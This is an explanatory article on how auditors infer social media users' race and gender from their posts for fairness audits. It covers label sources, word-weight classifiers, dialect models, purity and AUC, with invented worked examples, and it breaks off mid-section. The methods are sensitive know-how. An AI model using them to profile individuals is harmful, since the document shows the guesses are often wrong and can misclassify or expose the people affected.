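# Inferring the race and gender of social media users from their text for fairness audits

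## Why auditors guess race and gender, and what they compare

A fairness audit tests whether an AI system works worse for some groups of people than for others. The auditor runs the system on a set of cases, splits the results by group and compares them. On social media, auditors test systems such as software that looks for signs of depression in a person's posts, hate speech filters, and rankers that choose which posts appear in a feed. They usually compare racial groups, or men and women.

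To split the results by group, auditors need to know who belongs to which group, and for social media users they rarely do. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze wanted to find out whether depression detectors work equally well for different groups, such as Black and White users of Twitter (now X). Twitter never asked its users for their race, and the researchers who built the dataset removed the names before sharing it because the posts concern people's mental health. Aguirre and colleagues therefore guessed each user's race and gender from the words in the user's posts.

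Such an audit involves two models. The audited model is the system being checked for fairness, here the depression detector. The demographic classifier predicts a user's race or gender, and its prediction is called an inferred label. A self-reported label is the race or gender a person gives when asked, for example in a survey.

### Why the labels are missing

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives the usual reasons for gaps in demographic data: the institution never collected the labels, people declined to give them, or the records are inconsistent. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners at 26 organisations, and almost all called access to demographic data a significant barrier. They could usually get data on gender and age, but mostly not on race outside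 employment, health care and some financial services, partly because European privacy law gives race special protection. As a result, most of the practitioners never tested their products for racial bias.

Asking users for their race or gender is difficult. One interviewee's team at a social media platform surveyed users on whether they would share more about themselves, and the consensus was no, because people suspected that the platform would use the answers to decide what to hide from them. An outside adviser wondered whether any company would ever show millions of existing users a pop-up question about gender. Outside auditors often have even less information, and many of those in the study had to make recommendations without seeing the client's data.

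Existing labelled datasets also lose users over time. Researchers are allowed to share only the ID numbers of Twitter users, so anyone who reuses a dataset has to download the accounts again, and some will no longer be available. In 2019, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues tried to download three published sets of users labelled by race and could not retrieve 4.7%, 36.5% and 60% of the users, respectively (*Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, 2020).

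Advertising platforms label many of their users from account settings or browsing behaviour, but the users they fail to label are not a random sample. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on skewed ad delivery, these users are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low socioeconomic status, or to have a non-binary gender identity. An auditor who drops unlabelled users therefore excludes some of the people a fairness audit is meant to protect.

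Self-reported labels for social media users are scarce. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 X users who had answered a YouGov survey covering nine attributes, including race and gender. Only 17 of the 1,000 were Asian, and the team may not publish the linked data. *Polarization by Default* (2026), an earlier audit by the same four researchers, had no survey data, so they asked two language models to infer users' demographics from profile bios and sample posts. Minority status was "unknown" for 48.4% of the Twitter/X pool. The Bluesky and Reddit data had no bios, which cut the share with a detectable minority status to about 30%, so the researchers left demographics out of the analysis for those platforms.

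### Other sources of a guess

Names are the oldest clue, but many accounts do not use a real one. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) cites a dataset in which 66% of users had no proper name. The study's own labels came from running profile photos through face-recognition software, and the researchers discarded every user whose photo showed no face or more than one. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) lists other problems with photos: some users keep the default picture, and others change theirs after the researcher collects their tweets but before the software analyzes the photo.

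A third way to infer race is from location. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched the coordinates of tweets to US census areas of 600 to 3,000 people and looked up each area's racial make-up. About 90 million of the 16 billion messages in their 2013 archive, or roughly 0.6%, had coordinates they could match. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US lenders use to check for discrimination, estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and place of residence, neither of which a pseudonymous account supplies.

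Auditors are left with text, which they always have because the audited model reads it. A depression detector, for example, can't be tested on a dataset without posts. In their survey-based audit, Pagan and colleagues raise a problem with using text to infer race and gender. The language habits that lead a classifier to call an author Black or female may also drive the audited model's decision about that author, which would make the comparison partly circular.

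How easily auditors can infer a trait also affects whether they study it. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) observes that researchers often choose which groups to study based on the labels available. Race and gender are comparatively easy to infer from names and pronouns, while there are fewer such clues to disability.

### What an audit compares

The following invented counts show a depression detector's results for 1,500 users, assuming the auditor knows each user's race and who actually has depression.

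| | Black users | White users |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 60 | 160 |
| Depressed, not flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Not depressed, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Not depressed, not flagged | 360 | 760 |
| All users | 500 | 1,000 |

The share flagged is the number of flagged users divided by all users in the group. It is 100 out of 500 for Black users and 200 out of 1,000 for White users, so 20% in both cases, and on this measure there is no gap. (A gap is the difference between two groups in whatever the audit measures.)

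Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of depressed users whom the detector flags. Here it is 60% for Black users and 80% for White users. The false positive rate is the share of users without depression whom the detector flags. It is 10% for Black users (40 out of 400) and 5% for White users (40 out of 800). The detector flags the same share of each group overall, which hides both differences, because the higher rate of false alarms among Black users offsets the higher rate of missed cases.

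F1 combines recall and precision (the share of flagged users who are depressed) into one score. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of depressed users the detector flags, FP is the number of users it flags wrongly, and FN is the number of depressed users it misses. This gives 0.60 for Black users and 0.80 for White users. Comparing F1 between groups needs some care, because F1 also depends on how common the condition is. If a detector had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in two groups, its F1 would be 0.80 in a group where 20% of users were depressed and 0.71 in a group where 10% were.

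Hardt, Price and Srebro turned comparisons of this kind into formal conditions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Write Y for the true state (1 if the person is depressed), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it flags the person) and A for the group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds requires this and also the same equation with Y = 0, so the false positive rates must match too. The detector in the table fails both conditions. Tomar measures the failure as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, which here is 20 points. With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Tomar leaves out any group with fewer than 25 test cases because its rates are too unstable.

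A model that flags equal shares of each group satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues criticize this definition of fairness because it permits a model to pick the right people in one group and the wrong people in another, as long as the shares match. It also rules out a perfect model whenever the true rates differ between groups. Still, some systems can only be audited by comparing shares. A feed ranker has no correct answer to check against, so Pagan and colleagues took each group's share of the recommended posts and subtracted its share of the posts the model passed over.

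Which gap matters depends on what a flag does to people. Hardt and colleagues considered a favourable outcome such as getting a loan, where the injustice is refusing people who would have repaid. A depression detector that leads to an offer of help is similar, so recall is the natural measure to compare. For a hate-speech filter, the gap that matters is more often in the false positive rate, since each false positive is an innocent post that the filter hides or removes.

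All these measures use only three facts about each person: Y, Ŷ and A. When the auditor infers race from text, the values of A are guesses. A table of the same kind, called a confusion table, shows how good the guesses are by comparing people's true categories with the categories a classifier gave them. The next table compares self-reported and inferred labels for the same 1,500 users, again with invented counts.

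| | Inferred label: Black | Inferred label: White |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported label: Black | 400 | 100 |
| Self-reported label: White | 200 | 800 |

The purity of an inferred label is the share of people given that label who belong to the group. This is the demographic classifier's precision for that label. For "Black" it is 400 out of 600, or 67%, and for "White" it is 800 out of 900, or 89%. The classifier labels 80% of each group correctly, but the purities differ because there are twice as many White users as Black users, so it mislabels twice as many of them.

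In general, if a group makes up a share p of the sample, the classifier finds a share r of its members, and a share e of everyone else wrongly gets the label, then

purity = rp / (rp + e(1 − p))

Purity, the share of users labeled Black who are Black, depends on the makeup of the sample. If a classifier labels 80% of Black users (r) and 20% of other users (e) as Black, its purity falls from 67% to 31% when the Black share of the sample falls from a third to a tenth. A purity figure from one sample therefore does not carry over to another with a different mix of people.

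Real data show the same pattern. *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) gave a Twitter user a race label only when two classifiers agreed, and checked the method on users who had reported their own race. The method identified similar shares of the Black users (81.3%) and the White users (87.3%). But purity, the share of users given a label who had reported that race, was 93.3% for "White", 50.8% for "Black", and 20.0% for "Asian".

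### Identity, perception and dialect

Purity, as defined here, treats people's descriptions of themselves as the truth. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this racial identity from observed race, which is what others take a person's race to be. According to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019), studies of illness rates should use the race people tick on a form, while studies of discrimination should use observed race. Observed race may be based on looks alone or on an interaction that reveals language, accent or surname. The depression audit studies illness, which points to self-reported race, but a guess from someone's posts looks more like the impression a stranger forms in conversation.

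People can perceive the same person's race differently, and this affects how that person is treated. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, tracked drivers through police records in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, where officers record the race they perceive. Among drivers stopped more than once, 9% were recorded as different races at different stops. Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic rather than white, compared with an average search rate of 1.7%.

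Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) measured how often guesses of gender from text alone differ from a person's recorded gender. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* describes an online game in which players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch user and guessed whether the user was male or female. Each of the 200 users received about 210 guesses on average. The majority guessed wrong for 16% of the users, and for 10.5% both the majority and an automatic classifier were wrong. One of these users was a 16-year-old boy who wrote mostly to female friends and used hearts, and 77% of the players thought he was a girl. More guesses would not have helped, because he wrote in a way that readers associate with girls. Such cases limit how accurately any method can infer gender from text.

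Dialect, by contrast, describes the language rather than the person. African-American English has grammar and sound patterns that linguists have described in detail. Blodgett and colleagues note that not all African Americans speak it and that some of its speakers are not African American. Their model starts from the racial make-up of the area a user tweets from and learns which words go with it, but it scores each message separately, so a resident of a mostly Black neighbourhood can write a tweet that scores low for African-American English. They call the neighbourhood figures a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics. Field and colleagues found nine papers that used Blodgett and colleagues' tweets or model, and they stress that the corpus was never meant for inferring race.

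What an audit should measure depends on its purpose. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that dialect may be the most relevant category when the audited model scores posts for toxicity, whereas a legal audit may have to look at race itself. Andrus and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had worked on a system where the concern was how users treated one another, so the relevant category was perceived race.

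A demographic classifier may be tracking any of these, whatever its output is called, and which one depends largely on the labels in its training data. Some developers train on labels from paid annotators who judged users' race from their profiles. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that this assumes people can accurately perceive others' racial identity. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) tested how the same assumption about gender affects a classifier. They trained two classifiers on the same tweets by the same 2,607 users. One learned from the gender that users had stated in their public profiles, the other from the majority guess of nine annotators. Their overall accuracy on 11,196 new users was similar, at 85.3% and 83.4%. But the classifier trained on guesses had learned the annotators' tendency to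 mistake men for women, and it recognised only 79% of the men, against 86% for the other.

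## How a text classifier assigns race or gender

To build a demographic classifier, researchers start with users whose race or gender they know or assume. An algorithm finds the words each group uses more often, and the resulting model predicts the race or gender of new users from their posts. Researchers developed the standard designs in the 2010s. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now make the same prediction without this training.

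### From word counts to probabilities

The simplest design is a unigram model, which looks only at how often a user writes each word and ignores word order. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained one to predict race. It works in four steps:

1. Download up to 200 of the user's most recent tweets.
2. Count how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs. The vocabulary has about 77,000 words and leaves out very common ones such as "the".
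3. For each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latinx and Asian), multiply every count by a weight and add up the results.
4. Turn the four totals into four probabilities that sum to 1.

The method is called logistic regression. Write x_w for the number of times the user wrote word w, β_kw for the weight of that word for group k, and b_k for a starting value that each group has before the model reads anything. The score of group k is

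s_k = b_k + Σ_w β_kw x_w

and the usual way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax formula:

Pr(group k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the four results sum to 1.

A toy model with three words shows the arithmetic. The words come from *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, 2018), which trained a similar model on survey participants. In that data, "smh" ("shaking my head") was among the strongest predictors of an African-American user, "seriously" of a White user and "pho" of an Asian user. The weights below are invented. The example user has written "smh" three times and the other two words once each.

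| | Black | White | Hispanic/Latinx | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight of "smh" (3 uses) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "seriously" (1 use) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "pho" (1 use) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| exp(score) | 4.95 | 2.23 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Probability | 54% | 24% | 7% | 15% |

Many auditors keep only the most probable group, here Black, and discard the probabilities. This hard label is the same whether the model gave Black 54% or 99%. A single word can also change the label. If this user had never written "smh", the model would have given White 59% and Black 12%.

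A user who writes none of the three words gets a 55% probability of being White. That figure comes only from the starting values, which reflect the mix of groups in the training data. Real models have a similar default. *Using county demographics to infer attributes of Twitter users* (Mohammady and Culotta, 2014) found that its models tended to label users White if they wrote only very common words. The most frequent error was labeling a non-White user White.

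Training adjusts the weights until the model gives high probabilities to the recorded groups of the training users. With 77,000 words and sometimes only about 2,000 training users, the model can easily fit coincidences in the training data. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, give the example of a word like "John" that men in the training data happen to use three times and women never. Without a safeguard, the model would assign a probability near 1 that anyone who writes "John" is a man. The usual safeguard is a penalty on large weights, and the version that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used sets many weights to exactly zero.

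In Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's study, the strongest predictors of an African-American user included spellings ("naw", "bout") and names in the news ("trayvon", "beyonce"). The strongest predictors of a White user included "of". The model cannot separate dialect from interests or current events, but any difference between the groups helps it predict race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also tried topics, parts of speech, emotions and the word categories of a psychological dictionary, but single words predicted race better than any of these.

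More elaborate models often still use logistic regression as the last step. Wood-Doughty and colleagues also ran each user's tweets through DistilBERT, a small language model that converts a tweet into 768 numbers. They averaged those numbers over the user's tweets and fed the averages into a logistic regression instead of word counts.

### Where the training labels come from

The most direct source of training labels is a survey. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar paid US Twitter users $3 per study to fill in questionnaires, choose their race from the census options and give their Twitter handle. This produced 3,182 White, 374 African-American, 241 Latino and 140 Asian users. White users dominate partly because one of the studies was limited to them. The sample also includes only people willing to share their handle with researchers. The researchers left out the 193 people who chose "multiracial"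 or "other" because they were too few and too varied to model, so a classifier trained on this data cannot assign either label.

Paid annotators, who judge a user's race from the profile, are cheaper. Mohammady and Culotta tried to label 1,000 random US profiles using the photo, tweets and description, but could not decide on 230. A second annotator labelled 120 users. The two annotators agreed on 74 of the 76 users for whom both chose a group, but for another 21, one chose a group and the other thought it was impossible to tell. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliability on harder cases, because the calculation excludes them. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar found that models trained on annotators' labels predicted those labels much better than they predicted users' own survey answers, which suggests that the annotated users were easier to classify.

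The third source is what people write about themselves, such as "Black woman" in a profile description. Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted far more users than a survey could supply. They searched eight years of Twitter's 1% sample for profile descriptions containing any of ten words: black, african-american, white, caucasian, asian, hispanic, latin, latina, latino or latinx. They found 2.67 million users, 2.5 million of whom matched exactly one group. Many of these users were not describing their race, because "black" also appears in phrases such as "black sheep" and "black beans".

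To remove such matches, the researchers first looked through 177 million descriptions for words that people use after "I am" or "I'm a", such as "farmer". They then gave each profile a self-report score:

R = Σ_w (1 / D(w, q)) × (O_s(w) / O(w))

The sum runs over self-description words w within five words of the racial keyword q. D is the distance in words between w and q, O_s(w) is how often people use w to describe themselves, and O(w) is how often w occurs overall. If 40% of the uses of "farmer" are self-descriptions, "Black farmer" scores 0.4 and passes the cut-off of 0.35. In "Black beans farmer", the distance is two words, so the score is 0.2 and the user is excluded.

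The team used this score to build three datasets. The first, Query-Bigram, requires the racial keyword to come directly before a word for a person, such as "woman" or "guy". The second, Heuristic-Filtered, is less strict and uses four filters to remove descriptions that mention other colours, keywords followed by a plural ("white people"), 286 common phrases such as "black sheep", and keywords inside quotation marks. Both had few Hispanic and Asian users, so for the third, Class-Balanced, the researchers took all 7,756 Hispanic/Latinx users they had and the same number of top-scoring users from each of the other groups.

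| Dataset | Users | White | Black | Hispanic/Latinx | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Bigram | 112,000 | 51.2% | 40.8% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Heuristic-Filtered | 135,000 | 42.2% | 45.9% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Class-Balanced | 31,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

These labels contain errors. In the sample that the researchers used for tuning, 86.8% of the descriptions that passed all the filters were self-reports. When they read a new sample from the filtered dataset, they found that the score was correct for only 72.4% of the users. They expected a classifier trained on many noisy labels to outperform one trained on a few thousand clean labels, and for the smaller groups it mostly did.

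People who state their race in their profiles may not write like people who don't. If Black users with "Black woman" in their profile post about race more often than other Black users, a model trained on their tweets will learn their vocabulary and miss some of the others. Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared users who described their race with a random sample of a million users. Depending on race, 49% to 56% of the self-describing users had switched on location tagging, against 33% of the random sample, and about 60% of their tweets mentioned another user, against 22%. Bots in the random sample may explain part of this. The researchers also found differences between the racial groups in hashtags, phones and favourite words, but they could not tell whether these reflected race or the decision to state it.

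Mohammady and Culotta had already examined the same concern. Besides their random profiles, they collected 2,000 by searching for words such as "Black", "Latino" and "Chinese". The searched set was 19% Asian and 19% Black, while the random set was 3% Asian and 34% Black. The classifier trained on the searched set gave some of its largest weights to the search terms. Without the profile descriptions, its accuracy on that set fell from 77% to 67%. The unigram model of Wood-Doughty and colleagues uses only tweets, so it can't rely on profile descriptions, but its training users are still people who chose to state their race.

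### Learning from places

A researcher can also train a classifier without knowing any user's race. Mohammady and Culotta collected 5.7 million tweets sent from the 100 most populous US counties. For each county, they calculated the share of users who had written each word, then fitted a regression that predicts the county's racial make-up from those shares. The regression gave each word one weight per race. To classify a person, they added up the weights of the words the person had used and picked the race with the highest total. On random profiles, this method did almost as well as a model trained on hand-labelled users.

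Inferring people's race from county data is risky, because a word can be common in places with many Latino residents without being common among Latinos. Some of the strongest words in the model were place names, such as "Texas" for Latino and "sfo", the code for San Francisco's airport, for Asian. Writing about living in Texas therefore slightly raises a White person's score for "Latino". A follow-up paper, *Inferring latent attributes of Twitter users with label regularization* (Ardehaly and Culotta, 2015), supplemented the census figures with baby-name trends and data on who follows accounts typical of a group. (Ardehaly also published as Mohammady.) These sources give proportions for sets of users, and training pushes the model's average prediction for each set towards the known proportion.

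The model of Blodgett and colleagues also starts from census figures, but for much smaller areas, and its output describes language. The researchers kept 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users and assigned each user the average racial make-up of the areas they had tweeted from. The model has four word distributions, one for each census category (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), and each gives the probability of every word in the vocabulary. It is called a mixed-membership model because it treats each tweet as a mixture of the four distributions. The model assumes that this mixture resembles the racial make-up of the author's neighbourhood, but allows it to differ.

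Nobody knows in advance which words belong to which distribution, so the algorithm starts with a provisional assignment and improves it. It goes through the tweets word by word and reassigns each word to distribution k with a probability proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + απ_k) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of distribution k. N_wk is the number of times the word is currently assigned to k across all tweets, and N_k is the total number of words assigned to k. V is the size of the vocabulary, and β is a constant that keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero. The second fraction measures how likely k is, given the tweet's other words and the author's neighbourhood. N_m is the number of other words in the tweet, N_mk is how many of them are currently assigned to k, and π_k is group k's share of the neighbourhood's population. The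 researchers set α to 10, so the neighbourhood counts as much as ten extra words.

If a tweet has ten other words, two of which currently belong to the "Black" distribution, and the author's neighbourhood is 80% Black, the second fraction is (2 + 8) / 20, or 0.5. If the neighbourhood is 10% Black, the fraction is (2 + 1) / 20, or 0.15. The average tweet had about nine words, so the neighbourhood counted roughly as much as the text.

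A tweet's score for African-American English is the share of its words that belong to the "Black" distribution, averaged over the last 50 of 300 rounds. As *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes, a score can be high because of where the author lives or because of the words. For new tweets without a location, Blodgett and colleagues gave all four groups equal starting shares, so the score depends only on the words. Audits of hate-speech detectors have used the model heavily.

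To check whether the score tracks the dialect, Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that linguists had linked to African-American English. Thirty were at least as likely under the "Black" distribution as under the other three, and "iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely. The exception was "brotha", which has spread into general use. The score also tracked the dialect's grammar. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high scores as in tweets by users whose language matched White areas.

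The other categories are less reliable. An early version with only two groups, Black and not Black, put Spanish words in the "Black" distribution. The four-group version put them in the "Asian" distribution, along with other foreign languages. How much users drew on the "Asian" distribution had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three, so Blodgett and colleagues concluded that it works at least partly as a catch-all. An auditor would be wrong to take a high "Asian" score as a sign of an Asian author.

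Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar list several weaknesses of location data: census figures go out of date, African Americans are over-represented on Twitter, and people who tag their location are not typical users and may be tweeting away from home. Location is also little help in inferring gender, because nearly every neighbourhood is about half female.

### Gender

For gender, researchers found other ways to get labels in bulk. In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011) followed links from Twitter profiles to users' blogs, because some blog sites make users pick their gender from a menu. This gave them labels for about 184,000 users. To check the labels, they read 1,000 Twitter descriptions for phrases that indicate gender, such as "mother to 3 boys". The description matched the blog for all 136 users who had both such a phrase and a gender on their blog.

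One gender classifier recorded whether each word, word pair and short string of letters occurred in a user's text. Including names and descriptions, it used 15.6 million features. About 55% of the labelled users were women, compared with 83% of those who had written "cute" and 86% of those who had typed the heart "<3". Among users whose text contained a string of letters from the word "Google", 32% were women.

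Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, turned such a model into something that other researchers could use without any training data: a published list of words with a weight for each. They learned the weights from some 73,000 Facebook users who had reported their gender, about 14,000 bloggers and 10,000 Twitter users. To apply the list, a researcher calculates

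y = w_0 + Σ_w (weight of w) × (uses of w / all words the user wrote)

and labels the user female if y is zero or more, and male if it is below zero. Because the formula uses shares of words, it can compare people who post a lot with people who post little. If a word has a weight of 50 and makes up 1% of what someone writes, it adds 0.5 to y. Unlike the softmax formula, this one produces no probability. A user with a y of 0.01 gets the same label as a user with a y of 3, and an auditor who wants to know how sure the model is has to convert the scores first.

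All these methods rely on averages, and Bamman and colleagues studied people whom the averages don't fit. They collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 US users and assigned gender by first name, using government records of how many men and women have each name. A logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words predicted gender well. They then dropped enough men to balance the sample and had an algorithm sort the users into 20 clusters by the words they used, without using gender.

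Most clusters leaned strongly towards one gender, but their language varied, and several did not match the average for their gender. Women overall used slightly fewer dictionary words than men (74.2 against 74.9 per hundred), but users in the cluster with the highest share of women, 90%, used 75.6. Men swore more than women on average, but users in four mostly male clusters swore less than the average woman. Subject matter explained some of these exceptions. Men mentioned more named people, companies and teams, but women in the clusters about politics and technology mentioned them more often than the average man.

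There were 1,242 men in mostly female clusters and 1,052 women in mostly male ones, which is about 18% of the balanced sample. The tenth of women whose language the classifier scored as most female had social networks that were 77% female on average, compared with 40% for the tenth whose language it scored as least female. The boy whom most players took for a girl in Nguyen and colleagues' guessing game also wrote mainly to female friends. A text classifier's errors are therefore concentrated among people with particular interests and friends, and an audited model that uses the same posts may treat those people differently too.

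### What large language models change

With a large language model, the researcher writes an instruction instead of collecting labels and training a classifier. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave three models a person's name and country and asked only for a category. Labeling roughly 40,000 names with each of the two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost about $28 in total. An auditor could put a user's tweets in the same instruction, though the study used names, not posts.

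The researcher still needs users labelled by race and gender to check the answers, and labelling them raises the same difficulties as before. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tests models that can read both text and images on 263 social media users. Four annotators labelled these users, judging race mainly from how they looked in their selfies and gender from pronouns, first names and photos.

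A language model's guesses are also harder to explain than a unigram model's, because anyone can read a unigram model's weights, while a language model may use clues the researcher didn't intend. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes models that looked up Twitter accounts and guessed their owners' demographics. The models returned guesses even for suspended accounts, and they seemed to guess gender mainly from the user's name. An auditor may therefore believe that such a model inferred gender from someone's writing when it relied on their name.

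A unigram model always returns a label, however weak the evidence, but a language model may decline to give one. Pipal and colleagues ran their three models on nearly 18,000 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Haiku labelled 50.5% of them, refused outright for 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. Gemini labelled 90.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer, labelled 95.6%. With a language model, coverage (the share of people who receive a usable label) depends on the company's safety training as well as on the evidence.

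Whether a language model guesses or abstains also depends on the wording of the request. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether 18 language models would guess a user's demographics from a question that contained no clues to them. An instruction that encouraged the models to abstain made such guesses much rarer. Pipal and colleagues tried four wordings on 200 names per task, and every wording that reduced refusals also made the labels less accurate. The models behaved as if they had an internal confidence threshold that the researcher can't see or set.

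Dropping people whom a classifier labels "Unknown" changes who is left in the data. Haiku's "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters, so a researcher who drops them ends up with a group labelled Black that is younger than the real one, even if every remaining label is correct.

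## How often inferred labels match what users say about themselves

The best way to check a demographic classifier is to compare its labels with the users' own survey answers. Two teams did this in detail for race on Twitter, using the same group of survey participants. One team trained its classifier on those participants, and the other trained on different users.

### Race in a survey of Twitter users

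Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar ran the survey, which required participants to have a public Twitter account with more than 100 tweets. After paying participants, the researchers asked whether the account was really theirs and removed 22 people who said it was not. They also removed ten celebrity accounts, because celebrities were unlikely to have taken a survey for $3. They downloaded up to 3,200 tweets for each remaining user. The four groups they analysed contained 3,937 users in total, 81% of them White.

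Their unigram model used the 32,142 words that at least 1% of the users had written. They used cross-validation to test the model only on users it had not been trained or tuned on. They split the panel into ten parts, trained on eight, set the penalty on large weights with the ninth, and tested on the tenth, then rotated the parts until every user had been in a test set.

A separate model for each racial group scored how likely a user was to belong to it. The researchers graded these models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. For example, if two Black users score 0.9 and 0.4 and three other users score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the Black user scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

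| AUC of models that use | African-American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and income | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.659 | 0.618 |
| Surname | 0.681 | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.719 |
| Single words | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| All text features | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.797 |
| All text features and surname | 0.884 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.825 |

The highest figure, 0.884, requires a surname, which many accounts don't show. Text alone reaches 0.870, nearly all of it from single words. For Latino users, the surname is a better predictor than anything in the text.

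An AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and a model with a high AUC can still label many people as members of a group they don't belong to. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.866 means a cut-off low enough to find 80% of the African-American users also catches about 23% of everyone else. African Americans made up 9.5% of this panel, so about 26% of the users above that cut-off would be African-American. A stricter cut-off that finds half of the African-American users would raise that share to about 47%.

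Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also used a unigram model to assign each user to one of the four groups. It was right for 83.7% of the panel, but labelling everyone White would have been right for 80.8%. When they balanced the groups by repeating users from the smaller ones, accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They concluded that the models were not good enough for judging individuals and recommended them only for studying groups.

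The models also worked better among women, younger users and users with lower incomes. In samples matched for size, the AUC for telling African-American users from others was 0.858 among women and 0.772 among men. It was 0.878 for users under 26 and 0.759 for older users, and 0.853 for users earning less than $40,000 a year and 0.770 for those earning more. Education made little difference. The Black users such a model identifies may therefore be younger, poorer and more often female than Black users in general.

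### Testing a classifier on new people

All of these figures come from models trained and tested on the same panel. Auditors usually apply a classifier to people outside the panel it was trained on, and accuracy then tends to drop. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar measured this drop by training unigram models on other datasets and testing them on their own survey participants.

| Source of the training labels | AUC on users from the same source | AUC for African-American users in the survey |
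|---|---|---|
| Dialect scores, 26,009 users | 0.970 (average of four groups) | 0.729 |
| Annotators, 362 users | 0.954 | 0.798 |
| Annotators, 3,380 users | 0.946 | 0.859 |

The first row uses the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had scored with their dialect model. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar took users with more than 50 tweets in that collection and labelled them African-American if more than half of their tweets had a probability above 0.8 for that group. A second version scored each tweet separately and averaged the scores for each user, which raised the AUC on the survey participants from 0.729 to 0.802. Both versions did worse than the model trained on the survey (0.866), although they had far more training data.

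The 0.970 measures how well one classifier reproduces labels that the researchers had derived from another model's scores. Nobody had asked those 26,009 users about their race, so the figure does not measure how well the model identifies it. Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, nevertheless cite 97% as the dialect model's accuracy at detecting race and credit it to Blodgett and colleagues. In their own study, they labelled users African-American if the model's average probability over their tweets exceeded 0.8. This gave 168 users, of whom they rejected 32 (19%) after checking by hand.

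Models trained on the annotated datasets show a similar drop, which is steepest for Latino users. The model trained on the smaller set had an AUC of 0.912 for Latino users from that set and 0.603 for those in the survey, which is not much better than chance. The drop reflects both the change of people and the change from perceived to self-reported race.

Classifiers also become less accurate over time. The survey model gives a large weight to "trayvon", after Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whose killing in 2012 became national news, but the word is of little use for classifying recent posts. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite this kind of drift as one reason researchers need to be able to rebuild their training data. They collected their own data in 2019, so the same classifiers may be less accurate on posts from 2026 than they were in the study.

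### What 83% accuracy can hide

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested their classifiers on 3,572 of the same survey participants, those whose accounts they could still download. They trained one unigram model on about 2,100 other users whose race had been judged by paid annotators. It labelled 83.2% of the survey participants correctly, the highest overall accuracy of any model they tried.

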